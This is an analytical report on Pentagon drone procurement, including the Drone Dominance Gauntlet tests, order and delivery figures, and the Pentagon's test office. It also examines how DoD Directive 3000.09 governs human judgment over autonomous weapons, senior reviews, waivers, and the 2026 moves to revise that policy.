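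Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. She called test failures a natural and intentional part of the company's method. That is a fair defense of a crash over an empty range, but it is less convincing for a drone that came down during an exercise with soldiers. She did not say how many of the tests had failed.

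Most of this record comes from leaks, so it probably overstates how often things went wrong. The Navy's drone-boat office publicized a successful software demonstration in April 2025, but other uneventful trials presumably got no attention.

### The first Gauntlet

The Drone Dominance Program tested more openly. It invited 25 companies to its first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning, Georgia, from mid-February to early March 2026. They brought first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small and which a pilot steers into the target while watching video from the drone's camera. Soldiers, Marines and special operators did most of the flying, after only two hours of training on each system.

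Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* summarizes a webinar in which Travis Metz, who runs the program, described the missions. On the long-range course, pilots flew 10 km to a net, with checkpoints on the way. Pine trees along the route weakened the radio signals, which the organizers had not planned but found useful. On the urban course, pilots flew from rooftops and alleys and had to hit a target one room deep inside a building. Some companies also had their own pilots fly drones with live warheads for bonus points.

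After each mission, the troops answered questions about the drone. Metz said the answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measurement. That may be because troops are good judges, or because a pilot who has just hit the target tends to like the drone.

Accounts of the event differ on some details. Metz counted about 60 operators and about 800 flights, while DroneXL and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reported about 100 operators. Metz said the urban flights took place day and night, but Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the program did not test night operations or resistance to counter-drone defenses. Metz ran the event, so he is more likely to be right about the night flights. Everyone agrees that serious jamming was left for later rounds.

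The list of competitors also changed. ExecutiveGov published 25 names before the event, but DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) lists 26 in the results. Three of the original companies were missing and four were new, including two of the eleven winners, Skycutter and Nokturnal AI. DroneXL asked the department how Skycutter got in and had received no answer when it published. Some of the changes may only be partners competing under a different name, but the winner of an open contest should be easy to find on the list published beforehand.

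The program combined the mission results, the troops' ratings and an assessment of each company's production capacity into a score out of 100, and promised larger orders to companies that ranked higher. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* lists the scores and the orders known in the spring.

| Rank | Company | Score | Drones ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skycutter | 99.3 | Up to 2,500 |
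| 2 | Neros | 87.5 | 2,400 |
| 3 | Napatree Technology | 80.3 | Not settled |
| 4 | ModalAI | 77.7 | 2,240 |
| 5 | Auterion | 77.0 | 2,160 |
| 6 | Ukrainian Defense Drones | 72.9 | 2,000 |
| 7 | Griffon Aerospace | 72.0 | 1,920 |
| 8 | Nokturnal AI | 70.3 | 1,840 |
| 9 | Halo Aeronautics | 70.2 | Not settled |
| 10 | Ascent AeroSystems | 70.1 | 1,600 |
| 11 | Farage Precision | 70.0 | Not settled |

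Skycutter is a small British company with a factory presence in Atlanta, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). It entered the Shrike 10 Fiber, which it makes with the Ukrainian company Skyfall. The pilot controls the drone through a fiber-optic cable up to 12.4 miles long that unwinds behind it, so trees and jammers do not affect the link. But the cable can snag, and the drone cannot circle back for a second attack.

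The gap at the top of the leaderboard is large enough to be meaningful, but the last four companies finished within 0.3 points of one another, too close for their order to matter. Metz acknowledged that weather and differences between pilots affected the results. The event's officials called the leaderboard "a snapshot" of how the invited companies performed on these missions and said it did not identify the best drones in America.

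A high score is also weak evidence of how often a drone succeeded. DIU later wrote that only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10 km. That is exactly six out of 25, so the figure may refer to designs instead of individual flights. If it does, at least five of the eleven winners never reached 10 km.

### Orders and deliveries

The program planned to order 30,000 drones for about $150 million and receive them all within five months. Officials and the program's website have since given different totals.

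| Date in 2026 | Ordered | Shipped or delivered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30,000 | None yet | Plan |
| Early June | 20,000 | 2,960 | Program's leaderboard |
| 17 June | 30,000 | Nearly 2,000, plus a first batch | Officials' statement |
| 25 August | 22,320 | 13,440 | Program's order tracker |

The two June figures for deliveries agree. Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* reported that the military had accepted 1,040 drones by then and that companies had shipped another 1,920. But Metz said in the Department of War release that "We have ordered 30,000", when the leaderboard showed orders for 20,000.

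Tech Times attributes the missing 10,000 to Napatree, the third-place company, which had no contract yet. That cannot be right, because the largest order any company could get was 2,500. Even eleven orders of that size would total 27,500, so the program could not have reached 30,000 without giving some companies extra orders. Metz was probably describing the plan.

The later rise from 20,000 to 22,320 looks like the third-place order, because the difference of 2,320 is exactly halfway between the orders for second and fourth place. The third-place order went to Perennial Autonomy, which replaced Napatree on the list. Both companies have ties to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) also reports a bonus order of 2,000 drones for Neros. If the tracker left that out, the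 total was about 24,300, still well short of 30,000.

Deliveries were late too. Companies were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest about 75 days later. After more than five months, they had delivered 60 percent. Only Neros, Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon had finished delivering, and Perennial had no deliveries listed. The tracker marked every drone from Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones as "pending inspection", which could mean faulty parts, banned parts or slow inspections. DroneLife notes that the orders depended on a compliance check.

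According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the most likely cause of the delays is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and sensors that comply with the ban on Chinese parts. Program officials expected some shortages and wanted large orders to expose them and give suppliers a reason to expand. Late deliveries help officials identify the shortages, but they also leave squads waiting for drones.

### The second Gauntlet

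The program made its second contest longer and harder than the first. In June, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying event at Camp Grayling, Michigan, where officials judged performance, ease of use and the ability to produce in quantity. Nineteen companies advanced, according to *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry* (Terrill, 2026). Each then had to supply 120 drones for the final event, Alaska Native News reported. Supplying that many is a better test of a company's factory than supplying the 20 it had brought to Michigan.

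The final took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports the results as rankings in two missions, without scores out of 100.

| Rank | Deep strike | Close quarters battle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perennial Autonomy | Neros |
| 2 | Hyperscale | ORQA US |
| 3 | Neros | XTEND Reality |
| 4 | Skycutter | Vector |
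| 5 | Swarm Defense Technologies | ModalAI |

Separate rankings make sense because one drone is unlikely to be best at both flying 15 km and turning inside a hallway. Three of these companies (Swarm Defense, XTEND and Vector) had missed the cut in March. They may have improved quickly, or the new missions may have suited them better. Either way, a company's rank in one Gauntlet does not reliably predict how it will do in the next.

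Delivering on time did not guarantee a company a place on the lists. Griffon and Ukrainian Defense Drones had completed their first orders but did not make either list, while Perennial came first in deep strike although the August tracker showed no deliveries from it. These results seem inconsistent with the program's reputation for dropping companies that deliver late.

DIU said all 11 designs that flew the long-distance mission reached 15 km, compared with the 24 percent that reached 10 km in the first round. This is progress, but the comparison overstates it because the June qualifier had already removed the weaker designs.

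The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from these companies. The first publicly known order went to Neros, for 14,000 drones and their explosive payloads at more than $100 million, according to Defense Daily's *Neros Says Gauntlet II Order For Drones And Explosive Payloads*. Tech Times gives price caps of $4,500 for a long-range drone, $3,500 for a close-quarters drone and $3,250 for a munition. The Neros order would total $100.5 million at those caps, so the company seems to have received close to the maximum. Adding the munition nearly doubles the price of a close-quarters drone, so the program's goal of a $3,000 drone understates the cost of an armed one.

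DIU called this the program's "most demanding test to date". Metz had said beforehand that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force would jam radio links and satellite navigation throughout the missions. The announced results do not mention jamming, so it is unclear how much the companies faced or how it affected their drones. The program also planned a separate contest in October for "bomber" drones. Gauntlet 3 is due about six months after Gauntlet 2, and the last round about six months after that.

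### What the Gauntlets measure and miss

A Gauntlet is a good test of whether an ordinary soldier can learn to use a drone quickly. Metz said some companies with capable aircraft did badly because their controls were confusing or their instructions were poor. The contest also lets troops compare many drones on the same course, and it makes companies prove they can build what they advertise. Because of the two-hour limit, a drone that is better in expert hands may lose to one that is easier to learn, a tradeoff the officials openly accepted.

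The tests give much weaker evidence of reliability. The first Gauntlet's roughly 800 flights, spread among 25 or 26 companies, average about 32 each. If a drone made 32 flights without a failure, testers could be 95 percent confident only that its true failure rate was below about 9 percent. The second Gauntlet's 1,858 flights by 23 designs average about 81 each, which lowers that limit to about 4 percent. At a 4 percent failure rate, an order of 14,000 drones would include more than 500 duds. Both limits assume a perfect record, which few of the drones can have had.

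A two-week contest also doesn't show how drones hold up in storage. Batteries lose capacity, seals leak, and warheads must stay safe through a summer in a hot container. In the first Gauntlet, the companies' own pilots flew the live warheads, so it did not show whether troops could handle them safely. Under the program's documents, "munition readiness" had a larger role in the second round, with training rounds built into the drones. DIU has run a separate contest for warheads, which five companies won. It is unclear whether the services' weapons boards have finished reviewing these warheads or how long the drones have been in storage tests, if at all.

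Target recognition matters because many of the successful attacks at Fort Benning used some form of automated guidance for the final approach. The targets there were stationary, and software that can follow them in Georgia may lose a truck in snow or switch to the car parked beside it. The program plans to add moving targets, and cold, hot and high-altitude conditions, in the third and fourth rounds. By then it will have ordered more than 80,000 drones if the second purchase goes ahead as planned.

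A drone that loses its link might land, hover, fly home or carry on toward the last target it saw, and the difference matters greatly if it carries a live warhead. The pine trees must have caused some lost links, but the scores do not show what the drones did next. For the second round, Metz expected companies to offer either a link that was hard to jam or enough onboard software to finish the attack without one. Finishing the attack would count as a success in the contest, but whether it is safe depends on what the drone does if the target has moved or a civilian has walked into view.

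Some of the drones have had harder tests elsewhere, especially in Ukraine. Skyfall makes more than a million drones a year, and Nokturnal's supplier had delivered 10,000 of its Nightmare drones there by February 2026. Neros sent its first prototypes in 2023 and changed the design after feedback from soldiers. Combat use is better evidence of how the drones cope with jamming than any test on a training base. But Skycutter helped redesign the Shrike to remove its Chinese parts, so the version for American troops may have different motors or electronics from the one used in combat.

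American units have also run their own trials. In January 2026, Marines in California worked with DIU to evaluate fiber-optic drones for places where radio signals are poor. The Nightmare was also due to go to special operations tests in Nevada and to exercises in Morocco and Germany. It is unclear whether any of these trials covered storage, target recognition or lost links.

### The Pentagon's test office

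Hegseth's 2025 cut to the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office probably had little direct effect on these drones. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the cut left the remaining staff with more programs, some outside their expertise. It also ended the supporting work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. In August 2025 the office dropped 94 of the 251 programs on its oversight list, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote again on 12 August 2026 to demand a justification for the cuts and to object that the office had taken its public reports off its website, according to Defense News' *Pentagon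 scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether the Gauntlet drones or Replicator's systems were ever on the oversight list. DIU and a different Pentagon office, the Test Resource Management Center, run the Gauntlets, and the drone purchases are small enough that the test office would probably have had to choose to oversee them. It is less likely to do so with far fewer staff, and if it did, the public might not see its findings.

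## Human control over the use of force

The Gauntlets tested whether a drone hits what its pilot aims at. Directive 3000.09 covers drones whose software does some or all of the aiming. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, and Hicks signed the current version on 25 January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. It does not apply to unarmed drones, cyber weapons, mines, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, said other policies already governed cyber weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon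 systems* (2023).

The directive's central rule is that the design of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the place. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which "can then operate autonomously".

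The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who chooses or approves each target, though many people believe it does. The phrase appears nowhere in it. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that attack by themselves while an operator watches and can step in, often called "human on the loop", and systems that nobody can call back after launch. The Pentagon may approve either kind.

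Pentagon officials have helped to spread the mistake. In June 2026 one told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official may have been describing how American forces usually operate, but the policy does not require it. Some journalists wrongly report that the United States bans lethal autonomous weapons, an error the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects. Just Security makes the milder claim that the directive authorizes no offensive autonomous weapons at present. That still goes further than the text, which neither forbids such weapons nor approves any in advance, but leaves top officials to decide case by case.

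Under the more specific rules, a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get more instructions from an operator. Trained operators must be able to see what it is doing and switch its functions on and off. The services must test it realistically against an enemy who adapts. The rules aim to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the drafters added that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

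The testing rule applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon, and it covers semi-autonomous weapons too. A Gauntlet drone that steers itself through the last few hundred meters therefore needs realistic operational testing, even though DIU's contracts do not require it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon counts the Gauntlets themselves as that testing.

### Senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need unanimous approval from three top officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Two of the officials are the same at both stages.

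| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations with the real controls and training have confirmed it |
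| Bystanders | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to them | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Software | Plans follow the department's AI principles | Engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behavior |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished their review |

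For smaller programs, formal development begins after a preliminary design review. The directive requires both approvals for a weapon that the department will develop and field, so a finished drone bought from a company may need only the second. Fielding means making a weapon available for real operations, including under a prototype contract. Units can try out an autonomous weapon in an exercise without the second approval, but they cannot use it in real operations.

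Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to choose their own targets;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
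- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemptions cover only the review, so an exempt weapon must still allow for human judgment and go through testing and a separate legal review.

The services decide which weapons to submit for review. When they treat one as exempt, the acquisition rules are supposed to require them to record why. A working group of officials from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service asks. A service that wants a drone quickly is therefore the first to judge whether it needs a review that could delay it.

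The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The vice chairman or any of the under secretaries involved may request a waiver. The text does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or stop one reviewer from requesting a waiver when another objects. Hicks held this power while she was running Replicator. Feinberg, who holds it now, also supervises the portfolio manager in charge of buying small drones, so he could have to decide whether to waive a check on his subordinate's program.

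### Three drones on the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart of four questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon does not need senior review. The table applies the questions to a quadcopter that a pilot flies until software takes over for the final approach, a loitering munition whose operator marks the target, and a swarm that a brigade sends to destroy any armored vehicle in a 10 km square.

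| Question | Piloted quadcopter | Loitering munition | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it already passed senior review, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | Yes, semi-autonomous | Yes, semi-autonomous | No |
| Is it a supervised defense of people's bases, ships or vehicles against equipment? | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| Is it a supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles against equipment? | Not needed | Not needed | No |
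| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| Result | No senior review | No senior review | Senior review |

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows the quadcopter's software to home in on the target because the pilot selected it. A one-way drone that the pilot steers by hand until impact may fall outside the directive entirely, because it resembles a munition that an operator guides manually. Skycutter's fiber-optic Shrike, which won the first Gauntlet, is close to a wire-guided missile. The department has not said publicly whether it considers such drones manually guided munitions.

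The loitering munition does not need the review either, for the same reason, provided it has no other mode. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes need it, but the requirement depends on how they are "intended" to be used. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. If the Pentagon plans to use them only with an operator making that call, it can classify them as semi-autonomous, even though they can operate with more autonomy. A later change of plan, or perhaps only a change of settings, would require the review.

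The swarm needs the review because nobody has chosen its targets. An operator can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The drafters' examples of such a group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. They excluded general classes or types of target, so "any armored vehicle" does not qualify. If the swarm only found vehicles and an operator approved each attack, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the review.

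A third version is harder to classify. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm after one tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. Because the formation is a specific group, the swarm is nominally semi-autonomous. But the tanks scatter before it arrives, and the software has to decide which tanks in the area belonged to the formation. The directive does not settle whether the operator's original choice of the group covers the tanks the software selects.

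This would matter in a war over Taiwan. The outermost drones that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe would attack any ship they met. The directive would not bind Taiwan, but it would bind American crews launching LUCAS drones from Luzon. If an officer selects the invasion fleet as "a particular flotilla", the Pentagon could argue that such drones are semi-autonomous and skip the review. But the fleet may split up during the long flight, and other ships may sail into the area, so the drones would in practice be picking their targets.

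Underwater drones that wait for ships raise a similar doubt, because the directive would not apply to them if the Pentagon classified them as mines.

### Why most drones bought so far need no review

Most of the drones the Pentagon has described are easy to assess under the directive. A Ghost-X or C-100 from Replicator that carries only cameras is outside its scope because it is unarmed. An operator picks the Switchblade 600's target. A LUCAS that flies to coordinates strikes a place that a person chose, although it is unclear what other modes American models have.

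Counter-drone weapons, which made up nearly all of the 2026 delivery to Central Command, are an even larger group. Merops requires a person to decide whether to use lethal force, so it is probably semi-autonomous. An interceptor that fired by itself to protect a base from a massed drone attack would also be exempt if an operator supervised it.

The Drone Dominance Program buys mostly piloted drones. These are often called "AI-enabled", a term that covers both software that keeps a drone on a truck the pilot has marked and software that recognizes trucks and chooses one. The published accounts of the Gauntlets describe the first kind, with pilots flying most of the way and some automated guidance at the end. They do not show any drone choosing its own target, but they do not rule out that some could, and the Pentagon has not published what the software on each model can do.

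Software from seven companies, meant to make drones act as a group, was the part of Replicator most likely to raise the issue of human control. It needed senior review only if it assigned drones to targets that no operator had chosen, and the Pentagon has not said whether it did this.

A semi-autonomous drone is exempt from senior review, but it can still kill the wrong people if its guidance software loses the marked target. The review covers who selects targets, so the safeguard against errors like this is testing.

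### The drone dominance memo

Hegseth's July 2025 memo does not mention or change the directive. It also limits colonels' tests of autonomous drones, so the authority he gave them does not cover an armed swarm.

The memo may still make the directive harder to enforce, because Hegseth wants troops to modify drones and update their software quickly. The directive requires senior review of changes that make an existing weapon autonomous, and commanders may not make such changes without approval. But neither the memo's cybersecurity check nor its requirement for a commander's approval is designed to detect a change that makes a drone look for a new target when it loses the marked one it was following. Three senior officials once had time to apply the rule to a few large programs, but enforcement now depends on many units recognizing when a change requires senior review.

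### What is known about actual reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after senior review began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. But Hicks later pointed out that the United States had used autonomous weapons "for decades", citing the Aegis system on destroyers and the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles. Both are defensive weapons, a kind the directive exempts from review.

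Officials became less forthcoming after 2019. At a briefing for campaigners in January 2023, one declined to confirm whether any weapon had gone through the review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). In August an official who worked on autonomy told a reporter, "We have started that process," and said the details were not unclassified. The department's spokesperson then twice refused to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The August remark is the best public evidence that reviews have taken place, but it could mean anything from a first meeting to an approval.

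Officials gave only general assurances about Replicator. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported for the Associated Press that the program was expected to force decisions about which AI was reliable enough to use in weapons. When he asked whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, a spokeswoman would not say. Hicks's statement that Replicator and autonomous weapons were "not synonymous" did not rule out that some Replicator drones were autonomous weapons. There is no public list of which Replicator systems officials judged exempt or sent for review.

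Secrecy about a particular weapon's targeting software is reasonable, because an enemy could use the details to fool the weapon. The department disclosed the number of weapons reviewed each year when that number was zero, and an enemy would probably learn little from it.

Congress now gets more information than the public does. The defense policy act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The next year's act, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, added legal reviews to that report. It also requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice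 must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the section does not require anyone to publish it.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has granted any waivers. Congress is notified after a waiver is granted, so troops could be using a weapon before lawmakers learn that it skipped the review. The notice requirement would still make it hard to use waivers routinely without lawmakers finding out.

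### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the military approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the military did not release it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It says the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war.

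Doctrine does not approve weapons, so an offensive weapon that chose its own targets would still need senior review. Since 2012, the directive has also allowed for humans to monitor the use of force without initiating it. The chapter therefore changes policy less than it appears to, though it differs more from what officials tell the public. Asked about the chapter, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may be true of the newer AI tools, but Phalanx can select and fire at incoming missiles without an operator choosing each one.

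The passage Bloomberg quoted extends officials' argument for buying cheap drones to human control: adversaries are ahead or catching up, so the United States may have no choice. It does not name a country. The evidence for China is weak, because the Pentagon judged in its own 2025 report that the systems China advertises as using AI generally still need human operators. Russia is a better example. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence says Russia began using the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator, in February 2025. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and its account does not establish how often the drone chose targets correctly.

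Speed is also a better argument for autonomy in some weapons than in others. A ship facing 50 missiles cannot wait for an officer to approve each shot, but the directive already exempts that kind of defense. Jamming is a stronger argument than speed for an attack drone that spends hours flying to its target. The Pentagon could solve some of the jamming problem by having a person choose a specific target before launch, at least if the target is an airfield or a fixed radar.

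### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review every year. The update must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit four broad aims, including removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable.

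The order does not tell Hegseth whether to keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment." It defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which would allow a person to supervise without approving each attack. It also calls for rigorous testing. Trump complained that competitors were using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, which suggests that he did not mean to abandon it himself. Hegseth could plausibly claim that either a stricter or a looser directive followed the order.

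Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. According to his office, he also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire and whether an adversary might provoke an accident to turn a host country against American bases. He wanted answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were already hurrying to meet the 90-day deadline.

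No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Hegseth may have missed the date, or he may have issued a revision without releasing it, as the military did with the targeting doctrine. The order also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new rules could remain secret even if the directive is published. Until a new text appears, outsiders can only judge American policy by the 2023 version, which may no longer be in force. Congress should know more, because the law requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about changes to the directive and explain them.

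### The case for and against the directive

In 2023 Human Rights Watch credited the Pentagon with taking autonomous weapons seriously but called the directive an "inadequate response" to their ethical, legal and security risks. It wanted to know which weapons had been reviewed and who decides whether a review is necessary. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, its partner in the analysis, argued in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the policy could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. Campaigners generally want "meaningful human control", a stronger standard than appropriate judgment, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a ban.

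People who welcomed the policy partly agreed with the clinic about its effect. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that experts found the revision helpful because it explained an obscure process with a flowchart and a working group, without imposing major new limits. Officials may avoid a weapon if they do not know whether it is legal or permitted, and a clear procedure removes that doubt. Whether this is good depends on how strict the reviewers are, which is hard to judge because of the secrecy about reviews.

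The directive's main defenders helped to write it. Paul Scharre, who backed Replicator's emphasis on numbers at the 2023 House hearing, led the group that drafted the 2012 version. Scharre (2023) annotated the new text in *Noteworthy*. Horowitz told NOTUS in 2026 that he and his colleagues had written the current version to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the rewrite, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could help by putting human judgment over the use of force into law.

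The military has its own reason to want reliable weapons, since troops are often the people closest to a faulty one. This interest protects troops better than it protects civilians near a distant target, whose deaths do not make a weapon less useful in the same way. Reliability was also central to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough.

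A Government Accountability Office report from October 2026 gives some reason to doubt that the department's internal checks work as written. Auditors surveyed officials in charge of 10 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at 10 of more than 300 projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the directive requires monitoring before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review can reach troops, and the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts.

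Lawmakers have tried to make the standard firmer. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense policy bill would write the senior reviews into law and define human judgment more closely, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Weapons would have to allow human supervision, let operators stop an attack and take manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

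The supervision requirement could matter most for the drones that might be useful near Taiwan. If an operator must be able to intervene throughout the flight, the requirement would rule out an attack drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut its link. It would change much less if a stop button that works only while the link lasts is enough. The House committee's shorter version would have the Pentagon update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave most of these choices to the department.
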